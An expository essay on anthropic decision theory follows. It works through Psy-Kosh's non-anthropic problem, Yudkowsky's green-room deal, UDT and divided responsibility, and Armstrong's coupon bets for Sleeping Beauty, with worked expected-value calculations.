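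(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

She expects the others to reason as she does, so she calculates that yea will bring in an expected 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100, or $910. That is more than $700, so she says yea. If every decider reasons like this, the charity gets $550 on average. None of the ten has forgotten anything or received bad information, and they all want the same thing.

### Is the update to blame?

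The puzzle began as a reply to one by Yudkowsky, which used copies of a single person. In the discussion *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, Yudkowsky describes a logical coin that puts 18 copies in green rooms and 2 in red rooms on heads, and 2 in green and 18 in red on tails. He offers the copies in green rooms a deal. If they all accept, everyone in a green room gains $1 and everyone in a red room loses $3. The copies care about one another, so the deal is worth $12 to them on heads and −$52 on tails. A copy who wakes in a green room and becomes 90% confident of heads values it at

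0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60

Before the experiment, the bet had an expected value of 1/2 × $12 − 1/2 × $52, or −$20. Yudkowsky suggests that an agent who could rewrite herself would therefore stop updating on *anthropic* evidence, meaning evidence from her own existence or position. Another contribution, *outlawing anthropics dissolving the dilemma*, says that the agent in the green room has learned nothing that distinguishes heads from tails, so her credence should still be 1/2.

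This is what the Halfer Rule recommends, since somebody wakes in a green room either way. An EDT halfer values the deal at −$20 and rejects it, while an EDT thirder accepts it. So far, the case fits Briggs's pairing of EDT with halfing.

Psy-Kosh's reply uses a version without copies. Twenty different people draw marbles from a bucket that contains either 18 green and 2 red or 2 green and 18 red, and the people with green marbles face the same deal. Someone who draws a green marble has ordinary evidence about the bucket. One participant in the discussion called the point "extremely good" and agreed that this person's credence in the mostly green bucket should be 90%. Halfers and thirders agree on this too. Alice is in the same position when she learns that she is a decider, because in most heads worlds she isn't one. If the bad result showed that her update was illegitimate, it would count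 equally against updating on a marble. That is unacceptable, so Yudkowsky's diagnosis fails for Psy-Kosh's version, even if halfers can defend it for Yudkowsky's own version.

Wei Dai accepts the wider conclusion but applies it to choice. He blames Bayesian updating in general, on marbles as much as on waking up, and proposes a decision theory that does without it. A follower of UDT doesn't ask how likely tails is now. She asks how much her policy matters in each world. Saying nay instead of yea brings in $600 more on heads and $300 less on tails, so it is better by

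1/2 × $600 − 1/2 × $300 = $150

In the same discussion, a defender of UDT uses Boltzmann brains to illustrate what replaces a belief about one's position. A *Boltzmann brain* is a brain assembled by random fluctuations, complete with false memories. An AI that followed UDT would only note that most of the value it could create lay near brains that weren't Boltzmann brains, without concluding whether it was one itself.

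We can check that this leaves Alice's 0.9 untouched. Suppose that each decider can also buy, with her own money, a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Alice has a probability of 0.45 of being a decider on tails and 0.05 of being one on heads. A policy of buying the ticket at price c is therefore worth

0.45 × (1 − c) − 0.05 × c = 0.45 − 0.5c

in advance. UDT tells her to pay up to 90 cents, although at no point has she used an updated credence. It also tells her to say nay. So the same person bets on tails at 90% and gives the answer that was best at 50%. These fit together because her ticket pays according to the coin and her own purchase, while the donation depends on a policy that ten people share.

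### Is the expected value wrong?

Others in the debate keep both the 0.9 and the practice of acting on updated credences, and look for a mistake in the $910. One proposal divides the credit for a joint decision. If nine people decide together, each is responsible for a ninth of the donation. Yea is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100, or $110, and nay is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700, or $140. Nick Bostrom suggested this sort of division to Yudkowsky in conversation, as a way to cancel out the anthropic update. For the copies in green rooms it gives

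0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2

so they would refuse the deal, as they wanted to beforehand. Yudkowsky's first reaction was "Ewwww", though he wasn't comfortable with the alternatives. The division gets the right answers because it removes exactly the factor of nine that the update had introduced. It is harder to justify on its own terms, since a charity that receives $1,000 has $1,000, however many people caused it.

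A different complaint is that Alice has left out the cases in which she isn't a decider. She had a probability of 1/2 of not being one, and in those cases her credence in tails would be 0.1. If the deciders all say yea, she should then expect the charity to receive 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100, or $190. Averaging over both possibilities gives

1/2 × $910 + 1/2 × $190 = $550

which is the value of the policy. So $910 is not a miscalculation. It is what a decider should expect if everyone says yea. But whenever her reasoning leads her to say yea, the same reasoning leads the others to say it when she isn't a decider, and that costs the charity an average of $510. The evidential theorist in Conitzer's white room made a similar mistake when she judged a policy from a biased selection of the cases it covered.

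The other gap in Alice's calculation is the assumption that the others' answers move with hers. A follower of CDT takes them as given. Let r be her credence that any other deciders say yea, and suppose that otherwise they all say nay. With a credence of 0.9 in tails, her options are worth

U(yea) = 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × r × $1,000 = $10 + $900r

U(nay) = 0.1 × $700 + 0.9 × (1 − r) × $700 = $700 − $630r

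She should say yea only if r is above about 0.45. If the group has settled on nay, r is near 0, and she has no reason to depart from the plan, even though she is 90% confident of tails. This agrees with Taylor's theorem about CDT and thirder credences. It also has the theorem's limitation, because if she is sure that the others will say yea, she says yea too, and the group gets only an expected $550.

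So the policy and the credence conflict only for someone who updates and then treats her choice as settling everyone else's. Followers of EDT and TDT do this if they think the others reason as they do. They could avoid the conflict by choosing before they update, as UDT recommends, without changing their credence about the coin.

### Armstrong's coupon

Wei Dai remarked that UDT turns puzzles about self-locating belief into ethical ones. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, works out what this means for Sleeping Beauty. At each waking, Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, she considers a policy of paying x pounds for it. If she adds up her gains across wakings, the policy is worth

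1/2 × 2(1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she should pay up to 2/3 of a pound. If she thinks of the Monday and Tuesday wakings as two people and cares about their average gain, the policy is worth

1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1/2 − x

and she should pay no more than 1/2. These are the prices we would expect from a thirder and a halfer, but Beauty never uses a credence about the coin on waking. The only probability in either sum is the 1/2 from Sunday.

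Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her later self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. This lets him infer what Beauty does on waking from what she plans on Sunday. In some versions nobody exists on Sunday, and the coin determines whether one woman or two come into being. For these he also assumes that how a decision problem came about shouldn't matter, so the women should choose as if an earlier Beauty had planned for them.

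Selfish women need a further principle, because each wants the money for herself. Call them Beauty and Snow White. On heads only one of them exists, with equal probability for each, and on tails both do. Armstrong's principle is that if two problems offer the same possible joint decisions and the same utilities, people should choose alike in both. A causal theorist could object that this brings in evidential reasoning, since it treats the women's choices as linked. Armstrong replies that selfish agents would all want everyone to follow the principle. The result still depends on what "selfish" means. If Beauty counts a world where only Snow White exists as worth nothing to her, her expected gain is

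1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4

and her price is 2/3. If she cares about whichever woman exists on heads, because the two are psychologically identical, she loses x there as well and her price falls to 1/2.

| What Beauty cares about | Highest price for the coupon |
|---|---|
| A cause to which every waking contributes | 2/3 |
| The total welfare of her wakings | 2/3 |
| Their average welfare | 1/2 |
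| Herself, as a physical individual | 2/3 |
| Herself, as a psychological type | 1/2 |

In the averaging case, Beauty's highest price oddly depends on how many other people she includes in the average. With n others, it is 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n), which is 1/2 when n = 0, 4/7 when n = 1, and close to 2/3 when n is large. Halfers who treat themselves as a random draw from a group of observers face a similar problem, since their credences can change with the group they choose. Armstrong regards the two as closely analogous. But we can at least ask Beauty whom she cares about, while it is less clear what would make one group the right one to draw from.

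Armstrong uses *self-confirming linkings* to extend the theory to agents who aren't identical. A linking restricts the joint decisions two agents could reach, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both believe it. If two identical players in a Prisoner's Dilemma believe they will choose alike, both cooperate, and the belief is true. If they believe they will choose differently, both defect, and the belief is false. A follower of *anthropic decision theory* accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the probabilities an outsider would assign. Armstrong calls this the anthropic version of UDT. He claims only that following it secures certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory, and he leaves open how agents with different interests should divide those gains.

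### Do Beauty's probabilities mean anything?

Armstrong concludes that probability is "the wrong tool" for problems like Beauty's. Neither long-run frequencies nor a record of how often her guesses are right would settle her credence, because she could count per waking or per experiment. He thinks betting arguments fail too, since they depend on how much Beauty cares, at each waking, about herself at the others.

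Armstrong's other argument starts from a pairing close to Briggs's. An evidential theorist who uses the *self-sampling assumption*, which in Beauty's case is the halfer's rule, generally makes the same choices as a causal theorist who uses the thirder's self-indication assumption. Armstrong concludes that neither Beauty's credence nor her decision theory can be deduced from her actions, so there may be no fact that makes one credence correct.

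"Generally" is the correct word. In Conitzer's coloured rooms, a causal thirder declines the second ticket and an evidential halfer buys it. Online, Armstrong defended a stronger claim with a different pair. Someone who uses the self-indication assumption and divides responsibility for joint decisions, he wrote, always acts like someone who uses the self-sampling assumption and takes full responsibility. If a world has prior probability P(w) and contains n copies who can't tell themselves apart, the first person's weight for it is proportional to

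n · P(w) · 1/n = P(w)

which is also the second person's weight.

An opponent tested this with two coins. If both land heads, three women wake in three rooms. Otherwise only one wakes, and the coins determine her room. A sign tells each woman one room that she isn't in. All the women who wake must choose the same coupon for their charity. Coupon A pays $12 on two heads and nothing otherwise, while coupon B pays $6 on two heads and $2.40 otherwise. The self-indication assumption gives two heads a probability of 1/2, so with responsibility divided by three, A is worth $2.00 and B $2.20. The opponent put the self-sampling probability at 1/3, which, without that division, makes A worth $4.00 and B $3.60, so the two assumptions favor different coupons. Armstrong replied that the self-sampling probability should be 1/4, which makes A worth $3.00 and B $3.30, so both assumptions favor B.

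Both figures are defensible. The choice between them depends on whether the group from which she imagines herself drawn includes the woman in the room she has ruled out. Armstrong conceded that this was the familiar problem of choosing a group. The agreement returns if we divide responsibility by the same number of copies we used to raise the probability. But then, as the opponent said, the result is trivial. Someone who multiplies by n and then divides by n will always act like someone who does neither, but that doesn't show that the multiplication was meaningless.

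The main reply to Armstrong is that probabilities express a person's information about events, whatever she decides to do with it. When Beauty wakes up, it is either Monday or Tuesday. She could find out by looking at a newspaper, and her credence that it is Monday describes what she expects to read there. UDT may tell her how to act without using that credence, but she can still be more or less surprised by the date. Armstrong answered with harder cases. If nine of ten identical copies of him are about to see one thing and the tenth another, should he expect the rarer sight with probability 1/10, or 1/2 because identical copies don't count separately? If two copies are about to merge, does each have a 50% chance of dying? His critics agreed that such questions are confusing but didn't agree that this makes them meaningless. Beauty's case also doesn't involve copies, and the date is an ordinary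 fact.

*Beauty and the Bets* (2024), an online post that shares its title with Hitchcock's paper, maintains that hearing about a betting scheme shouldn't change anyone's credence in heads. Like Yamada, its author holds that halfers can accept the same odds as thirders by counting the second tails waking in the payoff instead of the probability.

The post also describes a bet on Titelbaum's experiment with two colours. Beauty can stake $3 to win $2 if the coin landed tails, and the bet counts only once per experiment however often she accepts it. If she accepts at every waking, she loses 50 cents on average. If she accepts only when she sees red, she gains 25 cents on average, because after heads she sees red only half the time. The post treats this as support for the halfer view, since halfers become more confident of tails on seeing red. But a commenter observed that thirders can follow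 the same strategy. Beauty could have found it on Sunday by comparing policies, without deciding what to believe on waking.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* applies the same separation to the disputed update rules. It holds that the self-indication assumption and some versions of the self-sampling assumption have independent justifications, so fitting badly with EDT does not count against them. Someone may still argue, separately, that a rule makes no sense as a rule of belief.

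These replies show that Beauty can have a credence before anyone offers her a bet, but not what that credence should be. Appealing to the newspaper doesn't help, since she would read "Monday" in two thirds of all wakings but at least once in every experiment. An opponent of Armstrong therefore still needs an argument like Elga's or Lewis's about what her evidence supports. Armstrong needs credences too, since his coupon is worth 2/3 or 1/2 only because Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday, based on the coin.
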